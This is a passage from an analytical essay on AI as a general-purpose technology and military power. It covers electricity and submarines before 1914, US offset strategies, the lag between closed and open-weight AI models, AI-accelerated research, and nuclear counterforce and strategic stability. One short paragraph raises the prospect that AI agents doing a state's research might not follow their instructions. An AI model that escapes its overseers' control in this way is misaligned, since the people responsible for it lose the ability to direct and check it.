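Drezner, writing in the same roundtable, finds the history persuasive but doubts that governments can use it, since nobody can tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose. Lists of military revolutions are also drawn up in hindsight. Drezner also complains that the theory leaves out politics. Spreading a technology creates losers, who may resist it, and the benefits may arrive decades after the politicians who funded them have left office. Ding concedes that the politics needs more study. He suggests that policies to spread a technology may struggle to win support because their benefits go to many scattered groups, whereas a favoured industry knows exactly what it stands to gain.

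### From the economy to the armed forces

Ding and Dafoe apply this theory to military power in four steps, using electricity as their main case.

First, a general-purpose technology affects armed forces through many applications, most of them undramatic. Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and electrical control of guns, rather than the death rays that writers of the late nineteenth century expected. These applications could still matter a great deal. British radio intelligence tracked German submarines in the First World War, and electrical range-finding and communications made possible the long-range gunnery of HMS *Dreadnought* and its successors. Hardly anyone predicted this combination of applications, and Ding and Dafoe think predictions about AI weapons deserve the same scepticism. They expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics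 and decision support.

Second, part of the effect is indirect. Electric motors made mass production easier, and mass production supplied armies. American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Electricity was only one cause of that output. The United States was also large, rich and out of reach of enemy bombers. For more general evidence, Ding and Dafoe cite the political scientist Michael Beckley, who analysed hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively.

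Third, the effects come late because organisations have to change first. The US Navy could have begun to use radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully. Senior officers opposed it because a captain with a radio could receive orders at sea, which threatened his authority aboard ship.

Fourth, the advantage goes to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry. Civilians have many more uses for a general-purpose technology than soldiers do, so they pay for most of its development and employ most of the experts. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, while civilians with similar skills could make about $100. The Army also had to switch its coastal forts from direct current to the alternating current that commercial power companies used, because running a separate system cost too much.

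### Electricity and the submarine

To check that these patterns belong to general-purpose technologies and not to military inventions in general, Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, which navies adopted in the same period. Their evidence gives this contrast:

| | Electricity | Submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Military uses | Lighting, telephones, radio, gun control, later radar | Attack, minelaying and reconnaissance |
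| Effect on civilian industry | Large | Very small |
| Speed of adoption | Radio: in the British fleet by 1900, a patchy global network by 1914. Electric gun firing: in the British navy from the early 1870s, central control in half the battle fleet by 1914 | First modern boat in 1900, substantial fleets in all leading navies by 1913 |
| Russia compared with Britain | Far behind | Much closer |

The last row is the most important. Russia's armed forces wanted electricity, so they trained scientists, subsidised manufacturers and tested new equipment. They did well in a few areas. Japan sent a delegation to study Russian electric mines in 1877, and Russian forces pioneered the jamming of enemy radio in 1904. But Russia had no leading electrical firms and imported essential parts, which it could not replace when war cut off the supply. In 1914 one of the two main Russian armies at Tannenberg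 had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. It lacked the expertise to encrypt its messages properly, so the Germans could read detailed marching orders, and they captured about 100,000 men. Britain had far more electricity per person and could call on civilian engineers for its signals work.

Russia did better with submarines than with electrification, which suggests that its failure to electrify its army was not due simply to poverty or conservative officers. It had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war and launched the first submarine minelayer in 1912. Its *Bars*-class boats sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, compared with 15 for British submarines there. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a country can build a few good submarines with a small group of specialists, but needs a whole industry to electrify an army.

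Ding and Dafoe's comparison is clever, but it doesn't isolate the effect as cleanly as they suggest. An army of millions needs thousands of telephones, whereas 18 submarines need only a few hundred trained men. Russia's general poverty could therefore have hurt electrification more because the task was bigger. Submarines also ran on electric batteries under water, and Ding and Dafoe note that Russia depended on Germany for diesel-electric engines. That dependence supports their view that the electrical industry mattered, but it makes the submarine a poor example of a technology that could do without an electrical industry.

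The difference in speed is also smaller than it looks, because Ding and Dafoe count radio from 1888, when Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves, but count submarines from the first modern boat. Measured from the first working equipment in a fleet, radio took 14 years to spread through the Royal Navy and submarines took 13 to spread among the leading navies. Electric gun control took about 40 years. A single application of a general-purpose technology can evidently spread as fast as any other weapon, and much of the long delay comes from counting many applications together, some of which start late.

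Germany would be a harder test of the fourth step. Its electrical firms, led by Siemens and AEG, were among the strongest in the world, yet Britain did better at naval radio intelligence. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that they studied only one general-purpose technology. One clear counterexample is enough to refute the idea that such technologies always help weaker armed forces catch up, but it cannot show how often a strong civilian industry decides the outcome.

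### The case for rapid catching up

Drezner and the political scientist Michael Horowitz expect general-purpose technologies to narrow military gaps. Private firms develop these technologies at fairly low fixed costs and sell them to anyone, so latecomers can buy them instead of inventing their own. Drezner contrasts them with prestige technologies such as space programmes, which need large public budgets. In 2018 Horowitz argued that if military algorithms resemble commercial ones, advances in AI should spread quickly to armed forces around the world and could shrink the American lead over China. But he thought the cost of computing might limit the most advanced AI to the richest countries.

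Ding and Dafoe reply that buying dynamos does not by itself electrify an army. The two sides are partly measuring different things. Horowitz's argument works well for single applications that a country can assemble from commercial parts. Ukraine, for example, built drones by the million with a much smaller defence budget than Russia's. Ding and Dafoe are concerned with changing the whole force, which requires skills that a country cannot import the way it imports equipment.

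Ding and Dafoe predict that a general-purpose technology will preserve the existing ranking of military powers only if the strongest armed forces also have the strongest civilian industry and good links to it. Russia's civilian AI industry is weak, so they would expect Russia to fall behind. China is a harder case because it has a large AI industry. Ding and Dafoe stress the weak links between its civilian and military information-technology sectors, but they rely on a book from 2013.

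### Does AI keep the slow timetable?

Ding and Dafoe estimate that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its main military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. American factories did not electrify on a large scale until the 1920s, four decades after the key inventions, and the deep-learning breakthroughs date from the early 2010s. They mention some evidence that the delay has shortened with each new general-purpose technology. The journal accepted their article on 2 December 2022, two days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they were judging much less capable AI than today's.

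Some researchers who follow AI closely still expect society to adapt to it slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effect on society. In their example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so patients benefit sooner only if regulators and hospitals also find faster ways to test drugs. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet.

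Pruet and colleagues imagine a much faster change, in which AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as quickly by 2030. By 2040, the field would have made what was once a century's worth of progress, and the last of America's twelve planned *Columbia*-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. The navy would have designed those submarines to hide from sensors that were long out of date. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, and acknowledge that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science.

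The scenario depends on AI speeding up research this much and on faster research quickly leading to equipment in service. Kapoor and colleagues could accept much of the first claim and still reject the second.

The best evidence on the first claim comes from AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining the developer Anthropic between August and October 2026. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

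Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. She writes that if each gain speeds up the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

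The headline estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

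AI agents have done worse in tests of less well-defined research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing for experiments, and the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They tested good ideas on tiny datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. The graders gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

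Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the text and may have preferred their own approach. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways in a repeat on one paper. Both developers had released stronger models by December. Still, the results are consistent with a review, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), which reports that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do.

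These results are compatible with METR's. AI speeds up research most where a computer can check the answer, which also helps to explain its success with mathematical proofs in 2026. Undersea sensing is less favourable because engineers have to build a new magnetic sensor and take it to sea to test it, whereas a program can test a change to an AI model in minutes or hours. Pruet and colleagues hope AI will help to discover superconductors that make such sensors practical, but in February 2026 they knew of no confirmed breakthrough. A doubling in AI research, where conditions are unusually good, is weak evidence for a tenfold increase in ocean physics by 2030.

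Many of the national security officials Pruet and colleagues interviewed thought adoption would determine how much AI changes armed forces. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared the problem of adoption to a feast in front of someone whose jaw is wired shut. The *Columbia* submarine programme shows how slowly a major weapon can enter service even when the technology is ready. If a navy needs decades to replace its submarines, a better sensor helps whoever can install it on something cheaper and quicker to build.

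War can speed up military change. Ukraine's forces reorganised around drones within about four years, which is closer to the 14 years for naval radio than to the 80 for electricity. Most of that change came from cheap electronics and human pilots, though, and relatively little from AI. In peacetime, commanders have less reason to hurry and more to lose from a mistake, especially where nuclear weapons are involved.

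Unlike electricity, AI might also break the old pattern by reducing the need for training. In Ding's theory, general-purpose technologies spread slowly largely because countries have to train so many people to use them. An AI model can write the software that connects it to an old database and explain the result to a novice. In the roundtable on Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is unique because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. If so, a country with few engineers could catch up faster than Russia did before 1914, provided that it had enough compute. AI would do much less to reduce the other cause of delay, resistance from officers who see a new system as a threat to their authority.

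## How large a military lead is and how long it lasts

The German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated the first practical radar in 1904, but Britain used radar to win an air battle against Germany in 1940. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow 2017), a US Air Force thesis, attributes this to purpose and organisation. Britain feared bombing, so it connected its radar stations to fighter squadrons and command posts in a single air-defence system. Germany had the stronger science but no such goal. It used radar sporadically and failed to recognise what Britain had built.

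A military lead can mean inventing a technology first, fielding it first (having it in service with trained people), or gaining something politically useful from it, such as deterring an attack. Germany's invention did not give it a lead in fielding. The United States has had equipment far ahead of its enemies' but has gained little politically from it. Technological dominance did not win the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to an essay from the Hoover Institution.

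### Three offset strategies

Since the 1950s the United States has tried three offset strategies, which are plans to use better technology to deter opponents with larger forces. The second and third each began when rivals had eroded the advantage from the one before.

President Eisenhower did not want to pay for an army as large as the Soviet Union's, so his "New Look" policy relied on nuclear weapons, including small ones for use against an invading army. The Diplomat's *A Tale of Two Offset Strategies* credits the policy with a 40 per cent cut in the defence budget between 1952 and 1956, although the end of the Korean War in 1953 would have allowed large cuts anyway. The Soviet army never attacked Western Europe, but this doesn't show that the policy worked, because Moscow may never have meant to attack. The Strategist's *The ephemeral offset strategy* (2016) calls the policy "arguably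 successful" and notes that one trial proves little.

The policy worked badly in smaller crises. Jackson (2014), in *Superiority at any Price?*, argues that a threat of massive destruction was not credible unless American survival was at stake. China took the Dachen islands from Taiwan's government in the 1954–55 crisis despite American nuclear superiority. American planners also knew that their lead was a "wasting asset", which led some officials to favour attacking the Soviet Union or China before the lead disappeared. Jackson still accepts that the strategy achieved its basic aim of letting the United States keep smaller conventional forces.

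By the early 1970s the Soviet nuclear arsenal matched the American one, so a threat to use nuclear weapons early in a European war was no longer believable. Soviet tanks and aircraft in Germany had also become as good as NATO's, and there were more of them. Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his research chief William Perry looked for a way to destroy tank armies before they reached the front. *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes the resulting programme, Assault Breaker. It combined an airborne radar that tracked vehicles, a ground station that turned the radar data into targets, and missiles that released guided anti-tank weapons over those targets. The system worked on a small scale in 1982.

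This second offset also included stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect. The Soviet General Staff concluded that guided weapons linked to sensors could have effects comparable to those of small nuclear weapons. Deterrence depends on what an opponent believes, so the strategy had some deterrent value before any war tested it. That test came against Iraq in 1991, and nobody knows whether the new weapons would have stopped a Soviet army that was several times larger and better trained.

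China studied that war closely. In 1993 President Jiang Zemin told the armed forces to prepare for "local wars under high technology conditions". CNAS describes what followed as an offset strategy in reverse, a plan to overcome an opponent's better technology. In its account, China would first find ways to fight with inferior technology, then reach parity in guided weapons, and finally move ahead. CNAS acknowledges that Chinese strategists do not describe their aims this way, so the three-phase plan is partly an American reconstruction. China does have the missiles, though, and they threaten the ports, airfields and aircraft carriers from which the United States would fight.

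Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a third offset in 2014 in response to Chinese and Russian modernisation. Ylli Bajraktari, who worked for Robert Work, the official in charge of it, explains the reasoning in *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (Manea, 2025). In 1991 the United States had spent months building up its forces at safe bases in Saudi Arabia, but in a war with China the build-up would be the first target. The third offset was meant to restore the American advantage through AI, autonomous weapons and closer teamwork between people and machines, so that American forces could find and strike an invasion fleet before it could land.

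The strategy moved defence planning away from counterinsurgency and towards China but did not fundamentally change the armed forces, according to a 2021 RAND history cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *An Unfulfilled Offset Strategy* (2024). The article blames the budget. Under Eisenhower the Air Force's share of military spending rose to 42 per cent, but there was no comparable shift after 2014. The magazine speaks for supporters of the Air Force and Space Force and wants more money for both, but the contrast in spending is a fair point. Bajraktari reaches a similar verdict without the budget argument. In October 2025 he still listed a working network between sensors and weapons as the top priority, and he said the task was to field the technologies chosen in 2014 rather than look for new ones.

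### How long the leads lasted

The American atomic monopoly lasted just over four years, from July 1945 to the Soviet test of August 1949. American leaders had expected it to last longer. Brow attributes part of the difference to spies, above all Klaus Fuchs, a Manhattan Project physicist who gave Moscow at least two years' notice of the plutonium bomb. The United States kept its lead after the monopoly ended, with far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union well into the 1960s.

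The US lead in long-range precision strike lasted much longer. The Diplomat's article on the offsets quotes the defence analyst Barry Watts, who found that it was still "a virtual monopoly" of US forces nearly two decades after the mid-1990s. Brow dates the lead in stealth from the mid-1980s to 2002. His end date is odd, because it is the year a think tank published its first papers on Chinese and Russian air and missile defences. A lead can end when a rival copies the technology, when a rival counters it, or when the leader starts to worry, and these dates may be decades apart.

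For AI, the closest public measure is the gap between closed models, which their developers keep on their own computers, and open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap by finding the first day any publicly available closed model reached an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

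The lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. It grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, and then drops. Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about four months on two other measures, one of them based on the length of task a model can complete.

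In cyber operations the gap is wider. Barry estimated for Epoch AI in October that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months, when the leading one was GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model then matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, which implies a lag of about five months between the two releases.

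| Lead | How it ended, or when analysts measured it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| British *Dreadnought* battleship, from 1906 | Germany built comparable ships | 3–5 years |
| US atomic monopoly, from 1945 | Soviet test in 1949 | 4 years |
| US stealth aircraft, from the mid-1980s | Rivals developed counters, by Brow's count in 2002 | Nearly 20 years |
| US long-range precision strike, from about 1991 | Rivals approached parity near their own coasts in the 2010s | About 20 years |
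| Closed over open-weight AI, all tasks | Raschka's measurement in December 2026 | 3 months |
| Closed over open-weight AI, cyber | Barry's estimate in October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Unlike the other rows, the AI rows compare products that anyone can buy or download, so no armed force had exclusive use of them. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lead is longer. The gap is also a poor guide to how the United States and China compare. The best open-weight model is Chinese, so Chinese developers as a group are at most three months behind on this index of public models, but neither country's armed forces have to rely on public models.

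### Why some leads last

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, from his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational capital countries need to adopt it. He calls the money requirement financial intensity. Organisational capital is the ability of armed forces to change how they work. If an innovation mainly costs money, rich states can catch up quickly, but if it requires armed forces to break up old units and give power to new specialists, even a rich state may fail, and a smaller one with fewer traditions to defend may overtake it.

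The theory gives sensible results for the offsets. A first atomic bomb required enormous industrial effort but little reorganisation, and the Soviet state was willing to pay. Precision strike required satellites, radars, command networks and armed services that would share information. In Brow's three cases, joining technology to strategy and organisation mattered more than scientific capacity or secrecy. He excludes the bomb from this finding because both superpowers reorganised so completely around it that neither gained.

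In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Andrea and Mauro Gilli (2019) put more weight on the weapons themselves. They argue that copying saved latecomers time and money before 1914 but, contrary to a common assumption, no longer does, because weapons have become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and every added part can interfere with others. Three loose screws, each protruding by less than an eighth of an inch, can spoil a stealth aircraft's ability to hide from radar.

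Complexity makes copying harder in two ways. The copier needs what economists call absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, machine tools and experienced staff that turn a stolen design into a product. Soviet spies learned how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough to copy them. The copier also lacks tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. Even the United States lost some of this knowledge for Fogbank, the codename of a material used in its nuclear warheads. When it tried to make more, most of the experts had retired and the records were thin, so recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

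Gilli and Gilli's main evidence is a comparison of Germany and China. Germany matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years, although its navy had halted research on some of the necessary technology. China had much more help from an economy and defence budget that grew many times over, foreign investment, and large-scale theft of designs. Yet about twenty years after China began its stealth fighter programme, Gilli and Gilli judged the aircraft still inferior to the American F-22.

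Some of the difference between three years and twenty may reflect how far each country had to come, rather than how hard the weapon was to copy. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial countries, and Gilli and Gilli credit its success to Krupp's steel and a superior chemical industry. China in the 1990s could build only old Soviet aircraft designs. Their evidence also ends in 2018. The Strategist adds that the American lead lasted partly because no other country could compete for much of the period, as the Soviet Union was collapsing and China was still poor. CNAS puts the Soviet economy at its height at about 40 per cent of the American one, and China's at 63 per cent in 2017.

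A rival may not need to copy a weapon to counter it. In the interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Gady (2019) raised the example of anti-ship missiles that cost up to about $1 million each, against $13 billion for an American carrier. Mauro Gilli replied that the United States can do the same to its rivals, since its bombers forced the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defence. He added that China would hardly be building its own carriers if it thought missiles were enough. But China may want carriers for use against weaker neighbours, and its missiles could keep American carriers away from Taiwan without making carriers useless everywhere.

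In the same interview he said that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away", because good drones were hard to build and vulnerable to simple countermeasures. Ukraine has since made millions of drones. Complexity protects a lead only where the complex weapon wins, and a cheap, short-lived drone does not need tolerances of a tenth of a millimetre.

### Does the same hold for software?

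Gilli and Gilli treat software as hard to copy. The F-22 has 1.7 million lines of code and the F-35 has 5.6 million, and software causes most of the delays in advanced weapons. But each aircraft's code is written for that aircraft alone and is useless without the right sensors, engine and flight controls. An AI model is more general, and once its weights are public, anyone with enough chips can run it without the tacit knowledge that went into training it.

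Building a rival model from scratch takes tacit knowledge, but the evidence suggests that this does not give the leaders a long lead. Developers have repeatedly matched the scores of closed models within two to six months, even though the leaders kept most of their methods secret. They did so with far fewer resources. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, partly because of US chip controls. The tacit knowledge needed to train a model seems to spread fairly quickly, or else other teams rediscover it.

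Horowitz's theory holds up better. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, but using someone else's is cheap. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If money is no longer much of an obstacle to using AI, the theory implies that who benefits will depend on organisation. An army still has to connect a model to its classified data, test it, train staff and decide which orders the model may act on. When the model is part of a missile or an aircraft, the engineering problems that Gilli and Gilli describe also apply.

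### From a technical lead to a usable one

A simple sum shows how much these delays matter. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of any country's performance. Suppose one state has a technology some months before its rival, and each then needs time to put it into service:

*Usable window = technical lead + rival's fielding delay − own fielding delay*

For example, a leading state might have a technical lead of 3 months, the size of Raschka's AI gap, and need 24 months to field the technology. If its rival needs 36 months, the rival fields the technology at month 39, so the window is 15 months. If the rival needs only 12 months, it fields the technology at month 15, so the window is −9 months, meaning that the rival fields it nine months before the leader.

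Fielding a technology a month sooner extends a military lead as much as adding a month to the technical lead, and when fielding delays are long, there is much more time to gain by shortening them. German radar before 1940 is roughly a case where the delay was longer than the technical lead. With the atomic bomb, the United States lost little of its lead to delay, because it used the weapon in war three weeks after the first test.

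The sum treats fielding as a single date and assumes that the rival needs the same technology and cannot find a counter. It also overstates the delay for later AI models. Most of the 24 months would go to secure networks, testing rules and training, and a force that has done this work once can replace a model fairly quickly. If both sides reach that stage and need a month for each update, the window is 3 + 1 − 1, or 3 months, and the technical lead matters again.

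In cyber defence, a lead of about five months was long enough to be useful because the defenders could start almost at once. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build complete cyberattacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities available to everyone about five months later. This is Anthropic's account of its own programme, and finding a flaw protects users only once they install the repair. The Firefox attacks, for example, worked from repairs that the developer had written but that had not yet reached users.

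### Could a small AI lead become decisive?

The four-year atomic monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948, so a three-month lead in AI may seem trivial. Some people who follow AI think the comparison is misleading, because AI can help build better AI. A developer with a slight lead could use its models to speed up research, use the improved models to speed up research further, and pull so far ahead that no rival could resist it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a position a "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

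The argument holds even if the lead stays the same in calendar time. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that two developers follow exactly the same path, one three months behind the other. At the old pace of research, the gap is three months of progress. If AI makes each developer's research twelve times as fast once it reaches a certain point on that path, the follower is still three months behind, but those months now amount to three years of progress at the old pace. So the steady lag in Raschka's figures does not prove that small leads will stay harmless. At the doubling that METR estimated for Anthropic in October, three months would amount to only six months of progress at the old pace, which is a useful advantage in some tasks but is unlikely to overturn the balance of power.

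Much therefore depends on how far the acceleration goes. METR's estimate is uncertain even for the present, and Cotra's extrapolation holds only if the gains keep compounding. If slow experiments or the supply of chips come to limit progress, the acceleration may level off well below twelve times.

The argument also holds only if the rival stays behind. A rival that steals the leader's model weights closes most of the gap in a day, but one that can only imitate the leader may fall further behind, because a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers at once. The American share of computing power is about seven times China's, but that ratio overstates any single developer's advantage, because many companies share the American chips and much of that capacity serves customers instead of research.

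The leader then has to turn better AI into military power before others react, and it faces the same delays in fielding weapons. Even a well-designed missile defence needs factories, radars and test launches. Defenders of the argument can answer that a sufficiently capable AI would shorten these delays by designing factories and running robots, or avoid them by attacking through computer networks. Cyber attack is the more plausible route in the near term because it needs no factory. But rivals can disconnect their most important systems, and a state that fears it is about to lose everything might sabotage the leader's data centres or threaten nuclear retaliation. Better AI research would not remove that nuclear threat as long as surviving missiles could reach the leader's cities.

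The leading state must also control the AI systems it has built, because its lead is of no use if they don't follow its instructions. A government that hands its research to AI agents to gain a few months has less time to check whether those agents follow instructions.

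## Strategic stability

No technical lead makes it safe to attack a nuclear power if enough of its missiles would survive to strike back. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability. It is the basis of strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more weapons.

Strategic stability has two parts. Crisis stability means that in a confrontation neither side expects to do better by attacking first. Arms-race stability means that neither side expects to gain much by building more or better weapons. Alexander Montgomery's *Double or Nothing?* (2020) defines stability by perceived incentives as well as real ones. A government that believes its missiles are vulnerable feels the same pressure to use them early, or to build more, whether or not it is right.

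### Deterrence and the temptation to strike first

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may fire because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

A simple calculation shows when this fear leads to war. Suppose a leader expects a loss of *F* from a war that his own side starts, a larger loss of *S* from a war that the opponent starts, and no loss if the crisis passes. If the opponent will attack with probability *p*, the leader loses *pS* on average by waiting and *F* by attacking. Attacking therefore looks better only if *p* is greater than *F/S*. When both sides' missiles are safe, striking first reduces the loss by almost nothing, so *F/S* is close to 1 and the leader would have to be nearly sure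 that an attack was coming. If striking first would cut the loss to a fifth, attacking looks better once *p* exceeds 20 per cent. The opponent can make the same calculation, which gives both sides more reason for suspicion.

Schelling concluded that weapons able to destroy only cities are less dangerous to peace than weapons able to destroy other weapons. A missile that can hit a city but not a silo is useful for retaliation but not for counterforce attacks, which aim to disarm an opponent by destroying its nuclear forces. By the same reasoning, a missile defence for cities can be destabilising, because it might stop the few missiles an opponent has left after a first strike.

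In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis applied similar reasoning to arms races. When states protect themselves, they often make their neighbours less safe, and the neighbours respond by arming. Jervis argued that this "security dilemma" is milder when defence is easier than attack. States cannot reliably defend their cities against a large nuclear attack, but they can protect the missiles they would use to retaliate. Two rivals can both do this, and neither then has to match every weapon the other builds.

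The same weapons can deter war in peacetime and encourage it in a crisis. If two states each have 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on every missile, each side's 1,000 warheads are a strong reason for the other not to start a war. But either side could fire just 20 missiles to aim two warheads at every enemy silo, and keep 80 missiles in reserve. With one warhead per missile, the same attack would take 200 missiles, twice as many as either side has.

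Putting missiles on submarines, which are hard to find, reduces the owner's need to fire early. But if those missiles are accurate enough to hit silos, they also make the opponent's silos less safe.

### Accuracy, sensing and the return of counterforce

Governments protect nuclear forces by hardening them (for example, in concrete silos), by hiding them, and by building more than an enemy could destroy. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (*International Security*, 2017) that all three methods have become weaker. Computers improved missile guidance and sensors, and the cuts after the Cold War left fewer weapons to destroy.

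A textbook formula shows why accuracy matters so much:

*P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)*

*P* is the probability that one warhead destroys a silo. *LR*, the lethal radius, is the distance within which the explosion destroys it. *CEP*, or circular error probable, is the median miss distance, so half of all warheads land within this distance of the target. The formula squares the ratio because warheads scatter over an area. The table shows the results when an attacker fires two independent warheads at each of 100 silos.

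| Median miss distance | Chance that one warhead destroys a silo | Average number of silos left |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the lethal radius | 0.16 | 71 |
| Equal to the lethal radius | 0.50 | 25 |
| Half the lethal radius | 0.94 | 0.4 |

The attack in the middle row leaves 25 silos intact. Halving the miss distance, as in the last row, gives the attack about a two-in-three chance of destroying every silo. Real attacks would go less smoothly. If one missile in ten failed, *P* in the last row would fall to 0.84 and two or three silos would survive. A fault common to every missile of one type could leave many more silos intact.

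According to Lieber and Press, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. Firing two warheads at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 silos intact in 1985 and only 2 in 2017. This change corresponds to a roughly fivefold rise in the ratio of a warhead's lethal radius to its miss distance. Better guidance and more precise measurement of the submarine's position at launch both contributed to the improvement.

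Greater accuracy also allows warheads to be less powerful. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) reports that a tenfold gain in accuracy would let planners cut a warhead's explosive power a thousandfold with the same chance of destroying a silo. An attack on American silos with current warheads might kill 1 to 7 million people, mostly through fallout. With the smaller warheads it might kill 10,000 to 40,000, which could make a leader more willing to consider such an attack. The smaller warheads would have to steer themselves at the end of their flight. If they could not rely on GPS, they would also need navigation sensors that engineers have not yet made small and reliable enough. Attacks on bomber bases and buried command posts would still require large warheads, so a full counterforce attack would kill several million people.

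Lieber and Press accept that neither superpower could have disarmed the other from the mid-1960s to the end of the Cold War. They think the stalemate has since weakened, partly because sensors have improved. In 1991 the coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send their data to commanders much faster. Lieber and Press conclude that further nuclear cuts could be dangerous, because cuts leave fewer targets while conventional missiles, missile defences and submarine-hunting forces keep improving. They expect the strongest states to protect their weapons from attack and weaker ones to struggle to do so.

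In an exchange with Lieber and Press, *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines are vulnerable. This is a serious gap in any claim that counterforce now threatens every nuclear state. It matters less to the claim that weaker states are vulnerable, since they may have few submarines or none. An article from Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank, describes the fear that such vulnerability will lead smaller nuclear states to "go early and go massively" before they lose the ability to retaliate.

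Other critics accept that more forces are vulnerable but deny that deterrence has weakened much. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the optimists' view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, because an attacker would still risk retaliation. The last row of the table supports this view. An attack that leaves 0.4 silos on average still has about a one-in-three chance of leaving at least one, whose missile could destroy a city. But if such risks are enough to deter any attack, it is hard to explain why the superpowers spent so much on weapons aimed at each other's missiles.

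### Finding submarines

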